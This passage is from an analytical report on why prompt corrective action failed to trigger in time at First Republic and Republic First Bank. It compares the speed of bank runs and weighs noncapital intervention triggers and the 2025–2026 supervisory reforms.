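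### First Republic: seven weeks on the top rung

First Republic tested the ladder under better conditions because it failed more slowly, closing 52 days after its first run began. It lent mainly to wealthy households, often through large mortgages that required only interest payments for the first ten years. The FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of First Republic Bank* (2023) puts the market value of the bank's loans and bonds at the end of 2022 at $27.5 billion below their recorded value, a shortfall larger than its $17.4 billion of equity. Most of the shortfall was in loans, which banks also record without regard to changes in market rates, so First Republic could report a leverage ratio of 8.51%.

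Customers withdrew $25 billion from First Republic on March 10, the day SVB closed, and $40 billion the following Monday. Over the weekend, the FDIC prepared a temporary bank to take over First Republic but then judged that it could get through Monday, which it did by borrowing heavily. On March 16, eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with First Republic as a show of confidence, and by March 24 the withdrawals had leveled off.

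First Republic was still in trouble because it had replaced cheap deposits with expensive loans, many of them from the Federal Reserve. On March 20 it produced a recovery plan that included raising $2 billion of capital, but its losses exceeded its equity by about five times that amount. On March 31 the FDIC lowered the bank's overall rating from 2 to 3 and its liquidity rating from 1 to 4. It told the board to carry out the plan, stop paying dividends on preferred shares and consider selling assets, business lines or the whole bank.

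First Republic's quarterly results, published on April 24, showed how much money had left the bank. Customers withdrew another $11 billion by that Friday, when the FDIC cut the bank's overall rating to 5. On Saturday the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco told the FDIC that First Republic's collateral would support no more borrowing. California closed the bank on Monday, May 1, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase the same day. The FDIC put the insurance fund's loss at $15.6 billion.

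PCA required no action in those seven weeks. First Republic had qualified as well capitalized in every examination cycle, and the outside reviewers hired by the FDIC OIG agreed that examiners had applied the rule correctly. The reviewers recommended that regulators consider triggers based on measures other than capital.

Even a trigger that reacted to the run would have been slow. Under PCA's ordinary timetable, restrictions based on March 31 figures would have begun only a day or so before First Republic closed.

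The FDIC knew without PCA that First Republic was in danger, and it had time to measure the problem and decide what to demand, but it could not make those demands achievable. The bank's assets were worth far less than their recorded value, so it could not raise cash by selling them without wiping out its capital, and nobody wanted to buy new shares in it. The FDIC wrote on April 28 that First Republic had not managed to sell any assets. The seven weeks were long enough to find a buyer that would protect all depositors. Most of the uninsured customers also withdrew their money in full during that time, which in principle leaves fewer people to share a loss with the insurance fund.

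The better opportunity to act came in 2022. First Republic had set a limit on how far rising rates could reduce the market value of its equity. It broke that limit in the second, third and fourth quarters, and each time management chose to keep monitoring the situation. The board approved the first two breaches. FDIC examiners noted the breaches in their reports but issued no finding. They had also accepted the bank's stress tests, whose worst scenario assumed outflows of $21.5 billion within 14 days. Actual outflows were about $104 billion. The reviewers thought earlier action might have reduced the loss, but did not claim it would have saved the bank.

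### How fast the runs were

*Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (St. Louis Fed, 2023), by Jonathan Rose, an economist and historian at the Federal Reserve, gives figures on the worst American bank runs since the Great Depression. The last column shows his totals divided by the number of business days.

| Bank and start of run | Deposits insured | Share withdrawn | Time | Average per business day |
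|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 7 business days | 4.3% |
| Washington Mutual, September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 12 business days | 0.8% |
| Wachovia, September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 15 business days | 0.3% |
| Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | 6% | 25%, with 62% more expected | 1 day | 25% |
| Signature, March 2023 | 10% | 20%, with 9% more expected | 1 day | 20% |
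| First Republic, March 2023 | 32% | 57% | 5 to 10 business days | 6% to 11% |

The averages hide the worst days. First Republic lost 14% of its deposits on the first day and 23% on the next business day. (Some official accounts give 17% for the first day, apparently because they divide by the deposits that remained afterward.)

At Washington Mutual's pace, SVB would have taken about 30 business days, or six weeks, to lose the deposits it lost on March 9. Even that would have been too fast for PCA, which gives a bank 45 days just to write a capital plan. The ladder has never been quick enough to respond to a run once it has begun. The 2023 runs differed because they also left little time for other responses, such as arranging a loan or finding a buyer.

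Rose doubts that phone apps and social media, which many people blamed, explain much of the speed of the runs. The depositors who matter in a run are mostly companies and other institutions, and large companies could already move money electronically in the late 1970s. An FDIC official described the run on Continental Illinois as "lightning fast," yet it took more than a week. Rose estimates that later technology saved depositors a few hours, or a day or two at most. He gives more weight to how closely the depositors were connected. SVB's customers shared venture capital backers, who advised them to leave. Many of Signature's crypto clients used the bank to pay each other instantly.

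Kelly and Rose compare the 2023 bank runs with runs on five crypto-asset platforms in 2022. The platforms' customers dealt with them almost entirely online, discussed them constantly on Twitter and had no deposit insurance, yet the runs lasted ten days on average and took out about 21% of the funds. Kelly and Rose also report research that found larger outflows at vulnerable banks that got more attention on Twitter, but the difference was about 2% of uninsured deposits, far too small to explain the run on SVB.

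The reason runs became faster matters to an overseer. If technology sped them up, every bank has less time to respond than it used to. If the cause was connections among depositors, the danger is concentrated in certain banks, and examiners can look for it in advance by asking who the large depositors are and whom they listen to.

### The runs that banks survived

The banks that failed were a small share of those that suffered runs that week. Cipriani and colleagues looked for runs that never became public, using confidential records of payments between banks. When depositors move money to another bank, much of it travels through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers. They studied 663 banks that sent at least 30 such payments a day, and counted a bank as suffering a run if its net outflow on any day from March 9 to March 14 was more than five standard deviations above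 its usual level.

By that test, 22 banks had runs, but only SVB and Signature failed in March. Some of the 22 lost cash equal to 10% of their assets in one day. The value of outgoing payments rose much more than their number, so a few large depositors were responsible. In a separate system that carries smaller payments, the economists found almost no sign of a run by ordinary customers.

Nineteen of the runs were under way on Monday, March 13. The evening before, the authorities had guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature, and the Federal Reserve had offered to lend against government bonds at face value. The invented bank above could have borrowed $50 million on those terms against bonds worth $40 million. The measures did not stop large depositors from running on Monday, though they may have prevented slower runs by small depositors.

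Banks survived by borrowing. All 22 borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, government-sponsored lenders to banks, and some also borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve. Their bond holdings did not change, which means they avoided the forced sales that cause the damage in the example. By the end of June, the average survivor's deposits had recovered relative to those of other banks, but it had to pay much higher interest on them.

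The study suggests that runs are hard to predict from a bank's accounts. Banks with less capital and more uninsured deposits were more likely to suffer one, but many banks with worse figures did not. Having publicly traded shares was a strong predictor, probably because depositors can all see a falling share price at once and infer that others are worried. But even this signal was imprecise, as only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20% had a run.

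### Sudden failure or visible decline?

If sound banks can fail in two days, no trigger will give enough warning, and banks have to hold more capital and cash to be safe. But if the banks had been visibly declining for a year, a better trigger might have left time to act.

California's regulator wrote in its closure order that SVB had been in "sound financial condition" until March 9 (DFPI). Many later accounts mention the bank's large losses but still describe the run as sudden, as if depositors had ignored published figures until that week. Kelly and Rose find this implausible because unrealized losses across the banking system had peaked in the third quarter of 2022 and were falling by March 2023, which would have been an odd time for sudden alarm about them.

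They argue that the banks had been losing customers and investors for months. SVB's deposits fell by 12.5% in the last nine months of 2022 and by 17.5% in total before the run began, while deposits across the banking system fell by about 3%. Signature lost a fifth of its deposits in those nine months. Silvergate lost about half of its deposits within days of the crypto exchange FTX's collapse in November. From March 2022 to March 2023, Signature, SVB and the California bank PacWest had the three steepest share price falls among 74 large and midsize banks, and First Republic had the fifth steepest. On this view, the March 8 announcements brought bad news to customers and investors who were already nervous.

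Kelly and Rose also doubt that bond losses and uninsured deposits explain which banks failed. In the third quarter of 2022, 722 banks had unrealized bond losses exceeding half their capital, and most of them never had a run. Among the four banks that closed, a trigger set at that level would probably have caught only SVB. Signature's and Silvergate's losses were too small, and First Republic's were mostly in loans. Kelly and Rose see the common factor as a business built around venture capital or crypto, two industries that had gone into recession in 2022.

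That explanation fits the six worst-hit banks well, but it was easier to see after the runs than before. PacWest and Western Alliance had similar businesses and survived. Kelly and Rose suggest that doubts about a bank's business model may also explain why Cipriani and colleagues could not predict the runs from balance sheets. This is possible but hard to test, because the main evidence that depositors doubted a bank is that they withdrew their money.

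Their evidence is strongest for SVB, where deposits, bond losses and examiners' findings had all been getting worse for at least several months. SVB had grown rapidly beforehand, as is common in bank failures, but defaulting loans, the usual cause, played little part in its collapse. First Republic is a harder case for them. An overseer watching for shrinking deposits would have had most of a year's notice at SVB but none at First Republic, whose deposits grew by 13% in 2022 and rose again on the day of the run on SVB.

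## Republic First Bank, 2024: a slow decline that the ladder recorded in one day

Republic First Bank of Philadelphia, which had no connection to First Republic, failed on April 26, 2024 without a sudden run. Its assets of about $5.9 billion were small by the standards of the previous year's failures. It had been weakening for years, and regulators met its managers almost every day in its last eight months. The leverage ratios in the FDIC Office of Inspector General's review show that PCA nevertheless recorded most of the collapse in a single step.

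| Date | Leverage ratio | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 7.54% | |
| End of 2020 | 7.43% | −0.11 |
| End of 2021 | 5.85% | −1.58 |
| End of 2022 | 5.27% | −0.58 |
| End of 2023 | 4.43% | −0.84 |
| After the write-down of April 2024 | −3.97% | −8.40 |

From 2014 the bank had grown by opening branches and often paying depositors more than its competitors. It held long-term property loans and bonds at low fixed rates, earned little, and depended on investors for new capital. When interest rates rose, its deposits cost more while its income from old loans and bonds barely changed. By June 2023 its net interest margin, the gap between interest earned and interest paid as a share of earning assets, was 0.67%, compared with an average of 3.16% for American banks a year later.

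In 2023 the bank's leverage ratio fell by 0.07 points a month, the kind of gradual decline Congress had in mind when it designed the ladder. At that pace, a bank takes more than 14 months to fall through a rung one point wide, longer than the roughly ten months PCA's full sequence of measures takes. If the trend had continued, the bank would have become undercapitalized in July 2024, significantly undercapitalized around September 2025 and critically undercapitalized in late 2026.

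On April 25, 2024, the board accepted that the bank would probably have to sell its bonds, and the resulting write-down wiped out its capital. Republic First went from adequately to critically undercapitalized, skipping the two rungs between, where PCA requires capital plans and limits growth. The state closed it the next day, citing its "unsafe and unsound condition" (Pennsylvania Department of Banking and Securities, 2024).

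### How the losses stayed out of the ratio

Like SVB, Republic First recorded many of its bonds at roughly the price it had paid. A bank may do this only with bonds classified as held to maturity, which it must intend and be able to keep until they mature. Bonds that it might sell earlier are classified as available for sale and appear on the balance sheet at market value. Losses on these bonds did not have to reduce regulatory capital, because banks could make a one-time choice to add them back, according to *Accumulated Other Comprehensive Income (AOCI) Opt-Out Election*, a note on the rule by the law firm Hinshaw. Republic First's capital ratios left out the losses on both kinds of bonds.

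At the end of 2023 the bank had unrealized losses of $356 million on bonds held to maturity and $200 million on bonds available for sale, or $556 million in all. Its capital was about $260 million (4.43% of $5.9 billion in assets). Counting the bonds at market value therefore puts its capital almost $300 million below zero. The last column of the table shows the same rough calculation for each month, as a share of the same $5.9 billion.

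| End of month, 2023 | Unrealized bond losses | Reported leverage ratio | Ratio after deducting losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | $530 million | 4.65% | −4.3% |
| October | $556 million | 4.59% | −4.8% |
| November | $617 million | 4.47% | −6.0% |
| December | $556 million | 4.43% | −5.0% |

These figures ignore taxes, but a tax saving of 21% would still leave losses of about $440 million in December, far more than the bank's capital. Foley's *Republic First is the good kind of bank failure* uses lower losses from regulatory filings, $425 million against equity of $290 million, and the bank is insolvent on those numbers too. Neither calculation includes the fall in the value of the bank's fixed-rate loans.

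The bank's capital may have been gone much earlier. In September 2022 examiners noted that losses on its available-for-sale bonds equaled 55% of total capital. A year later the held-to-maturity portfolio was 1.6 times as large as the available-for-sale portfolio and had lost slightly more per dollar. If those ratios also held in 2022, the combined losses were about 150% of capital 19 months before the bank failed.

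Two accounting steps brought these losses into the ratio:

1. The bank concluded that it could no longer hold its held-to-maturity bonds until they matured, so it had to reclassify them as available for sale. That step alone would have left regulatory capital unchanged, because the ratio excluded losses on those bonds too.
2. The bank then had to judge whether it would more likely than not be forced to sell the bonds before their prices recovered. Once it answered yes, it had to subtract the whole loss from its income, and so from its capital.

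The second step depends on a forecast of the bank's cash needs. In its report for September 30, 2023, the bank stated that it would not have to sell the bonds, and in April 2024 it stated that it would. The losses were $530 million in September and about $500 million when the bank finally counted them. The ratio collapsed because the bank no longer expected anyone to lend to it, even though the bonds had, if anything, recovered a little.

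### What supervisors did with 28 months

The FDIC flagged Republic First for interest rate risk in December 2021, when its leverage ratio was still 5.85%. A feud on the board took up much of 2022. Examiners asked for the bank's capital plans that May and got no reply. The bank then missed a June deadline. After an examination in September, they lowered its overall rating from 2 to 3 but left its rating for sensitivity to market risk at 2, even though they had flagged the bank for interest rate risk. A memorandum of understanding in February 2023 required a three-year capital plan, but the bank never produced a viable one.

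The bank's new managers announced a $125 million capital raise on March 10, 2023, the day SVB failed, and abandoned it in July. The bank's overall rating fell to 4 in the June 2023 examination. In August the FDIC's regional director approved a consent order, which, unlike a memorandum, is legally enforceable. The bank received a draft of the order two months later.

On September 22, 2023, the bank corrected its last three quarterly reports because its auditors had found a problem with the value of a tax asset. The corrected figures put its total risk-based ratio for March 31 at 9.93%, just under the 10% required of a well-capitalized bank. Also on September 22, the FDIC told the bank that it had dropped to adequately capitalized, its first step down under PCA, in March, almost six months earlier.

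PCA's only new restriction was that the bank needed the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits, which the FDIC granted at once. The bank used the permission mainly for reciprocal deposits, an arrangement in which banks swap parts of large deposits so that insurance covers the full amount. This gave large customers a reason to stay, but it added about $300 million to the deposits that the insurance fund had to cover.

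On October 10, 2023, the examiner in charge recommended lowering the bank's overall rating to 5, writing that "a liquidity or capital failure is highly probable". Three days later, the FDIC began looking for a buyer. Everyone involved knew that the bank could continue past October 30 only if it could state in its quarterly report that it would not have to sell its bonds.

The bank made the declaration, relying partly on a group of investors who had agreed to put in $35 million. The FDIC stopped the sale and never sent the downgrade letter it had drafted. In November it asked the bank for evidence to support the declaration, but the reply contained no new information. The FDIC still improved the bank's management rating from 4 to 3 in January 2024 and replaced the consent order with a second memorandum in February, citing improvement in the bank's condition.

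The outside accountants who reviewed the failure for the inspector general found too little evidence for either decision. The leverage ratio had fallen from 5.03% to 4.43% between June and December. The FDIC answered that the new managers had steadied the bank's cash position and found investors, and were already working on the urgent problems, so it did not need a formal order to compel them. It conceded that its written explanation should have been more thorough.

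Some figures support the FDIC's view. The net interest margin had risen to 1.15%, and the bank's borrowing capacity tripled in December. But the promised $35 million would have covered only about an eighth of the bank's capital shortfall at market values. Adding the $65 million the board hoped to raise from other investors would have covered only a third. A consent order might not have changed much either, since it could not make anyone supply the rest. The more serious mistake was probably to treat a small capital raise as a reason to stop preparing for failure.

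The investors withdrew on February 28, 2024. They said the bank had not met their conditions, which included filing its 2022 accounts, according to S&P Global's *Republic First becomes the 6th largest bank failure since 2010* (2024).

### When a lower rung cuts off credit

The ladder's milder steps had placed few direct limits on Republic First, but they led its lenders to restrict credit. Under the Federal Reserve's *General Information*, a guide to its lending facility for banks, a bank rated 1, 2 or 3 and at least adequately capitalized generally qualifies for primary credit. A bank rated 4 or 5 can get only secondary credit, which costs more and usually lasts overnight. Republic First lost primary credit in August 2023, after its rating fell to 4. When its PCA category changed in September, its Federal Home Loan Bank refused to renew a $100 million loan.

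A rating of 5 would have cut off secondary credit as well. Supervisors discussed this several times before deciding not to downgrade the bank in November. FDIC officials told the reviewers that such consequences play no part in ratings. Still, an examiner who knows that a rating could close a bank within weeks has a reason to hesitate, so a ladder that attaches such consequences to examiners' judgments may delay them.

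Preparing for failure also hindered a private rescue. S&P Global reports that news of the FDIC's search for a buyer in October 2023 made it harder for the bank to find investors. They had little reason to pay for a bank that might soon be available with government assistance.

Republic First had $660 million of debt due in August 2024, partly to its Federal Home Loan Bank and partly under the Federal Reserve's emergency program of March 2023. Its strategic plan of February 27 relied on secondary credit from the Federal Reserve to refinance the debt. On April 2 the Federal Reserve told the bank's board that it could not count on that credit. Secondary credit is for banks that will soon return to ordinary funding, or for winding up a bank in an orderly way, and Republic First's last attempt to raise capital had just failed.

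That notice led to the write-down 23 days later. Without the loan, the bank expected to have to sell bonds, so it had to count the losses on all of them, which made it insolvent. Its reported capital therefore depended on its access to credit, which in turn depended on its rating and reported capital.

The decisions to restrict credit determined when the bank failed, but they did not cause the losses behind the failure. If the Federal Reserve had agreed to lend, the bank might have kept reporting a positive ratio for months. It might even have recovered if interest rates had fallen far enough, since its bond losses shrank by about a quarter between the end of November and late January. Waiting for that would have meant betting the insurance fund's money on interest rates, much like the gambles PCA was supposed to stop.

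The same sequence would be more harmful at a bank that was weak but solvent. In the time condition, a measure that cuts off funding can increase *v*, the speed of the bank's decline, and so shorten the time available on the next rung.

### An orderly failure that still cost $667 million

In *A Long, Slow Demise*, Emily McCormick (2024), an editor at a magazine for bank directors, contrasts the closure with the panic of 2023 and calls it "a process that worked". It did work for depositors. Fulton Bank took over substantially all the deposits, and the 32 branches were to reopen under its name from the next day, according to the FDIC's *Fulton Bank, N.A. of Lancaster, Pennsylvania Assumes Substantially All Deposits* (2024). The FDIC had searched for buyers in October and started again on April 8, more than two weeks before the write-down.

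The FDIC estimated the insurance fund's loss at $667 million, or about 11 cents per dollar of assets. That rate is half the average for failures from 2008 on, but PCA is meant to close banks while they still have capital. The loss is also much larger than the roughly $240 million of negative capital the bank reported, probably in part because a buyer also has to value the bank's low-rate loans at current interest rates.

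It is unclear whether the six months after October made the loss larger. The reviewers worried that the additional insured deposits had increased the fund's exposure. The FDIC pointed out that the best bid in April was $10 million higher than the best in October.

The inspector general's report found that the FDIC had applied PCA correctly, but that the law did not take unrealized losses into account. Like the earlier review of First Republic, it found a need for noncapital triggers. The First Republic review's recommendation on such triggers was still open in November 2024.

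### Should bond losses count at once?

The simplest remedy would be to deduct bond losses from capital as they arise. The objection is that sound banks would then move down the ladder whenever interest rates rose. A government bond worth 80 cents on the dollar today still pays in full at maturity, and a bank with loyal depositors may never need to sell it. Higher rates also make cheap deposits more valuable, but capital ratios leave that gain out, so deducting only the bond losses would make such a bank look weaker than it is.

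Counting unrealized losses in regulatory capital would affect many banks. Walker (2026), in *US regionals take $18bn AOCI hit in Q3*, reports that these losses reached 15% of core capital at American regional banks that quarter. *AOCI reinclusion would push 10 US banks below capital requirements* bases its figure on an analysis of 26 lenders. Yet most of the 722 banks that Kelly and Rose identified as having large bond losses never had a run.

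Market values also move too fast for PCA's timetable. Between the end of November 2023 and January 26, 2024, Republic First's bond losses fell by $163 million, or 2.8% of its assets. A capital ratio that included those losses would have risen by about 1.4 points a month, but the full PCA sequence can keep up with changes of only about 0.1 points a month. A bank near a threshold could fall below it and recover before the regulator had reviewed its capital plan.

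These are good reasons not to tie PCA's automatic penalties, let alone its closure deadline, to every movement in bond prices, but they are weaker reasons for leaving the losses out of the trigger altogether. Unlike most banks with large bond losses, Republic First was also losing depositors and lenders, so it probably could not wait for prices to recover.

Counting just the losses on Republic First's available-for-sale bonds would have been enough to reveal its condition. S&P Global put the company's tangible common equity, which normally includes those losses, at 1.73% of assets at the end of 2023. That is below PCA's 2% closing threshold, but PCA calculates tangible equity from regulatory capital, which excluded those losses at Republic First.

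American regulators proposed in 2026 to make more banks count these losses, phasing in the change over five years (Jones Day, *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*, 2026). The change would apply to banks with roughly $100 billion to $700 billion in assets (Fox Rothschild, *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*), so a bank of Republic First's size could still leave the losses out. Larger banks could avoid much of the effect by classifying more of their bonds as held to maturity, as Republic First had done with about 60% of its own. The Federal Reserve has scheduled a vote on final capital rules for December 10 (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026).

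## Proposals to trigger bank intervention by signs other than capital

Deducting bond losses would make PCA's capital trigger more accurate, while a noncapital trigger would respond to how a bank is run or funded, even if its capital looks ample. In March 2024, GAO asked Congress to consider noncapital triggers and suggested basing them on interest rate risk, concentrated assets or poor management. Other possible triggers are rapid growth, heavy reliance on uninsured deposits and a falling market value.

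### What these signs showed at Silicon Valley Bank

SVB would have triggered most of these indicators at least seven months before its run. PCA has no thresholds for them, so the dates depend on the thresholds a regulator would have chosen.

| Sign | SVB's record | When a trigger could have fired | Time before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth | Assets up 198% from 2019 to 2021 | End of 2021 at the latest | 14 months |
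| Uninsured funding | 94% of deposits at the end of 2022 | Probably years earlier | Years |
| Concentration | Deposits mainly from start-ups and their investors | Throughout | Years |
| Management | Six findings on liquidity management, later a lower management rating | November 2021, August 2022 | 16 months, 7 months |
| Interest rate risk | Unrealized losses above half of capital | Report for June 30, 2022, due a month later | 7 months |
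| Market value | Third steepest share price fall among 74 banks in the year before the run | During that year | Depends on the threshold |

Rapid growth was one of the earliest warning signs. According to GAO, Signature's assets grew by 134% over the same period, compared with a median of 33% for 19 similar banks. A growth threshold of 100% would have flagged both banks.

Uninsured deposits and a concentrated customer base were part of SVB's business model, so a trigger based on either would have been active nearly all the time. Supervisors could use such a sign to identify a fragile bank, but not to estimate when it might fail.

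Interest rate risk changed much faster. SVB's unrealized losses rose from roughly 10% of its capital at the end of 2021 to 110% in the third quarter of 2022. If they grew steadily, they passed 50% in the spring, and the June 30 report would have shown it. On PCA's ordinary timetable, a capital plan would have been due in mid-September and the regulator's answer in mid-November. With three more months to find investors, as in the earlier example, the new capital would have arrived around February 12, 2023, less than four weeks before the run.

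There would have been just enough time to act, but the sum needed would have been enormous because SVB's losses were by then about as large as its capital. In March 2023, an attempt to raise about $2 billion was enough to frighten its depositors. At the end of 2021, SVB could still have sold many of its bonds at a loss it could easily absorb. A trigger based on losses that have already happened therefore fires after the repair has become expensive.

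A trigger based on how much a bank would lose if interest rates rose by two percentage points could have prompted intervention while rates were still low. But it would have needed a reliable estimate of that loss, and examiners found in November 2022 that SVB's own interest rate models were unreliable.

### GAO's proposal and the Federal Reserve's unfinished rule

GAO and others have criticized PCA's reliance on capital since the 1990s. In a 2011 study, GAO recommended that regulators consider adding other triggers. Section 166 of the Dodd-Frank Act had already required the Federal Reserve to create an early remediation framework by January 2012 for certain large bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) and certain large nonbank financial companies. The framework had to use forward-looking measures as well as capital.

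The Federal Reserve proposed a rule for large bank holding companies in 2012 but never finished it. GAO's November 2024 report describes the triggers that section 166 allows, including measures of liquidity, weaknesses in risk management and market indicators. It also gives Federal Reserve officials' reasons for not making the rule a priority.

The officials argued that other rules already met much of this need. The liquidity coverage ratio, for example, requires large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals, and a bank that falls short has to notify its regulator and submit a plan. The officials also feared that penalizing a bank for falling below that ratio would defeat its purpose. A bank holds liquid assets to spend in an emergency, but it may hoard them if spending them moves it to a stricter rung. They also worried that a bank's trading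 partners might try to move a market indicator if they knew what it would trigger.

GAO replied that Congress had left it to the Federal Reserve to balance such concerns against the need to act early. The officials acknowledged that important parts of the 2012 proposal were still missing, including its market-based triggers and limits on payments to shareholders. In May 2025 the Federal Reserve's chair wrote that the agency would continue to assess its options, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

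Regulators can also build noncapital triggers into their own procedures. In August 2023 the FDIC told examiners to consider a stronger measure whenever a bank had left a problem uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. Under that policy, examiners would have had to consider escalating their concerns about Signature Bank as early as 2019. GAO doubted that the policy would have produced timely action, because examiners could still have decided not to escalate. The Federal Reserve gave its examiners ten factors to weigh but often no measurable criteria, so GAO recommended adding such criteria.

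A regulator can also turn its expectations of management into enforceable standards. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has had such standards since 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Its examiners told GAO that problems were easier to escalate when they could cite a regulation. The FDIC proposed similar standards in October 2023 and later withdrew them. The Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, has no such standards.

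Congress had not acted on noncapital triggers by February 2026. On August 7, 2026, Federal Reserve staff told GAO that they were still evaluating their escalation procedures.

### The turn to material financial risk

While these recommendations remained open, the agencies narrowed the grounds on which examiners can act. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) released principles directing its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. In April 2026 its heads of supervision, Guynn and Williams, issued a stricter version, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), which set minimum levels of probability and harm. The OCC and the FDIC wrote a comparable standard into a regulation, published in the Federal Register (2026) and in force since November 2. The Federal Reserve did not join that rule (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”*,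 2026).

| Regulator | To issue a finding that a bank must correct | To take enforcement action over an unsafe practice |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Significant probability of significant harm to the bank's finances | Abnormal probability of abnormal harm, where abnormal means substantially higher than significant |
| OCC and FDIC | Material harm that one could reasonably expect under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions | Material harm is likely |

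In each case, harm that has already happened also counts. Besides harm to the bank, the OCC and the FDIC can base findings on a material risk of loss to the insurance fund or a violation of banking law. Examiners at all three agencies can still make suggestions about lesser problems, but banks do not have to follow them.

The agencies say that examiners had spent too much time on policies, procedures and paperwork. They also want clearer standards and more room for a bank's board to use its own judgment. SVB is one of their main examples. In *Modernizing financial regulation*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, points out that SVB had dozens of open findings when it failed and concludes that "more findings do not equal better supervision."

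GAO reviewed much the same record and asked for rules that would force regulators to act. Both sides agree that SVB's supervisors were too slow. *Bowman* argues that a long list of minor complaints distracted them from the bond losses and the deposits likely to be withdrawn quickly, so a shorter list should speed them up. This is plausible, but several of the supervisors' findings at SVB, including the six on liquidity, concerned those dangers.

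The new standards could also slow examiners down. Federal Reserve officials delayed action on SVB partly to gather more evidence, and under the new principles they must be able to support an estimate of how likely and severe the harm would be. Guynn and Williams ask only that the estimate be plausible. They also say that a loss is clearly significant if it would leave the bank less than well capitalized with its assets valued at market prices. SVB met that test by the third quarter of 2022. The Federal Reserve's policy comes close to a noncapital trigger on this point, but it only permits a finding, while GAO wants a rule that requires action.

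Some of the 36 comments on the OCC and FDIC proposal objected that by the time harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent. Others warned that the standard would exclude dangers that are improbable but severe, as a bank run is. The agencies kept the word "likely" for enforcement and pointed to the lower standard for findings. They argued that supervisors could have used that lower standard to address SVB's risks in advance, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022 (Federal Register). They may be right that supervisors could have issued a finding, but SVB already had 31 findings. It never received an enforceable order, and the rule makes those orders harder to issue.

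The agencies and their critics also disagree about whether poor procedures predict financial trouble. The agencies write that commenters asserted this link without demonstrating it, and that the agencies' own experience contradicts it, but the agencies offer no data either.

Other changes affect how quickly supervisors notice a problem:

- In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing all its open findings on safety and soundness, and it has closed or downgraded some that did not fit the new principles, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*.
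- In September the agencies raised from $3 billion to $6 billion the size below which a healthy bank can go 18 months between full examinations instead of 12, as a new law required (EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026)). A bank as large as Republic First could now qualify while its ratings were good.
- Bloomberg Government's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025) mentions a plan to cut the Federal Reserve's supervision staff by roughly 30%.
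- The Federal Reserve also plans to raise the size at which tougher standards begin, as Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reports.

Size thresholds already work as a crude growth trigger. One of them moved SVB to a stricter supervisory team in 2021. If the thresholds were higher, a bank growing as fast as SVB would spend longer under the lighter regime.

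The Federal Reserve has also commissioned a new review of SVB's failure from the consulting firm Starling. Its first interim report concluded that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, and that a 2018 law loosening bank regulation did not make supervision ineffective. The second blamed the division of authority between the Federal Reserve's board in Washington and its regional banks (EconoTimes). According to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026), the first report mainly assessed three earlier government reviews. Senators had questioned Starling's independence in a letter to Bowman (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) because of the firm's apparent ties to Randal Quarles, who oversaw the looser rules of 2019.

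### More time, more false alarms

An earlier trigger helps when a weakness grows slowly. In the time condition, it adds rungs above the point where capital starts to fall, so the regulator can begin sooner, but the response still takes as long as before. Once SVB's customers had started to leave, regulators had less than two days to act, and even a perfect daily measure of deposits would have added nothing to what they already knew.

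Intervening sooner causes more false alarms. If PCA had treated all 722 banks with large bond losses in 2022 as undercapitalized, they would have had to limit their growth and write capital plans, although most of them never had a run. Regulators could require several signs at once before intervening, such as large losses, rapid growth and mostly uninsured deposits. That combination fits SVB very well, but it would be chosen with hindsight, and it would have missed Signature, whose bond losses were much smaller.

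Some signs are also easier to dispute than a capital ratio. Two examiners can disagree about whether a board is competent, and the bank will usually contest the harsher judgment. Precise criteria would settle some of these disputes, but the OCC and the FDIC refused to define "likely" numerically or to set a period in which the harm must occur. They thought a number would give "a false sense of precision" (Federal Register). Without a number, regulators keep much of the freedom to wait that PCA was meant to limit.

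### When the warning starts the run

A public trigger can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. The company with $2 million in one account, from the earlier example, should move its money once it thinks its bank has more than about a 2% chance of failing. Suppose the regulator published the list of 578 banks that the model of bank failures flagged at its lowest cutoff. About 5% of those banks would fail within a year, so the company should leave any bank on the list, even though 548 of them would have survived the year. If the withdrawals caused some of those 548 to fail, the list would look more accurate than it had been.

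The company could run the model itself, since the model uses public accounts. An official list is more dangerous because all depositors see it at once and know that the others have seen it too. Falling share prices seem to have had this effect in March 2023.

A trigger based on the share price could also drive the price down further. If a falling price forces a bank to stop its dividend, investors have a reason to sell, and the price may fall to the next threshold. Traders who had bet against the bank would profit from pushing the price to that threshold. Federal Reserve officials raised this concern about the market indicators in the 2012 proposal.

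One reply is to keep the trigger confidential. Examiners' ratings are already secret (Federal Reserve), and depositors did not learn of SVB's downgrade in August 2022. But secrecy protects only triggers that use secret information. Anyone can calculate a bank's growth from its public reports, so if regulators published a growth threshold, outsiders would soon compile a list of the banks above it. The consequences of a trigger can also reveal which banks have met it. Investors notice a canceled dividend, and Republic First's lenders reacted when its rating and PCA category fell. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to see whether regulators acted on time, although GAO and the inspectors general can check afterward.

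Another reply is to tie the trigger to a bank's practices, as GAO proposes. Depositors would learn less about solvency from an order to repair a faulty stress test than from a warning that the bank may fail, and management can comply with such an order without finding new investors. A trigger based on First Republic's own limit on interest rate risk would have prompted intervention more than eight months before its run, while the bank was still growing. However, if breaking a limit had automatic consequences, banks would have a reason to set looser limits.

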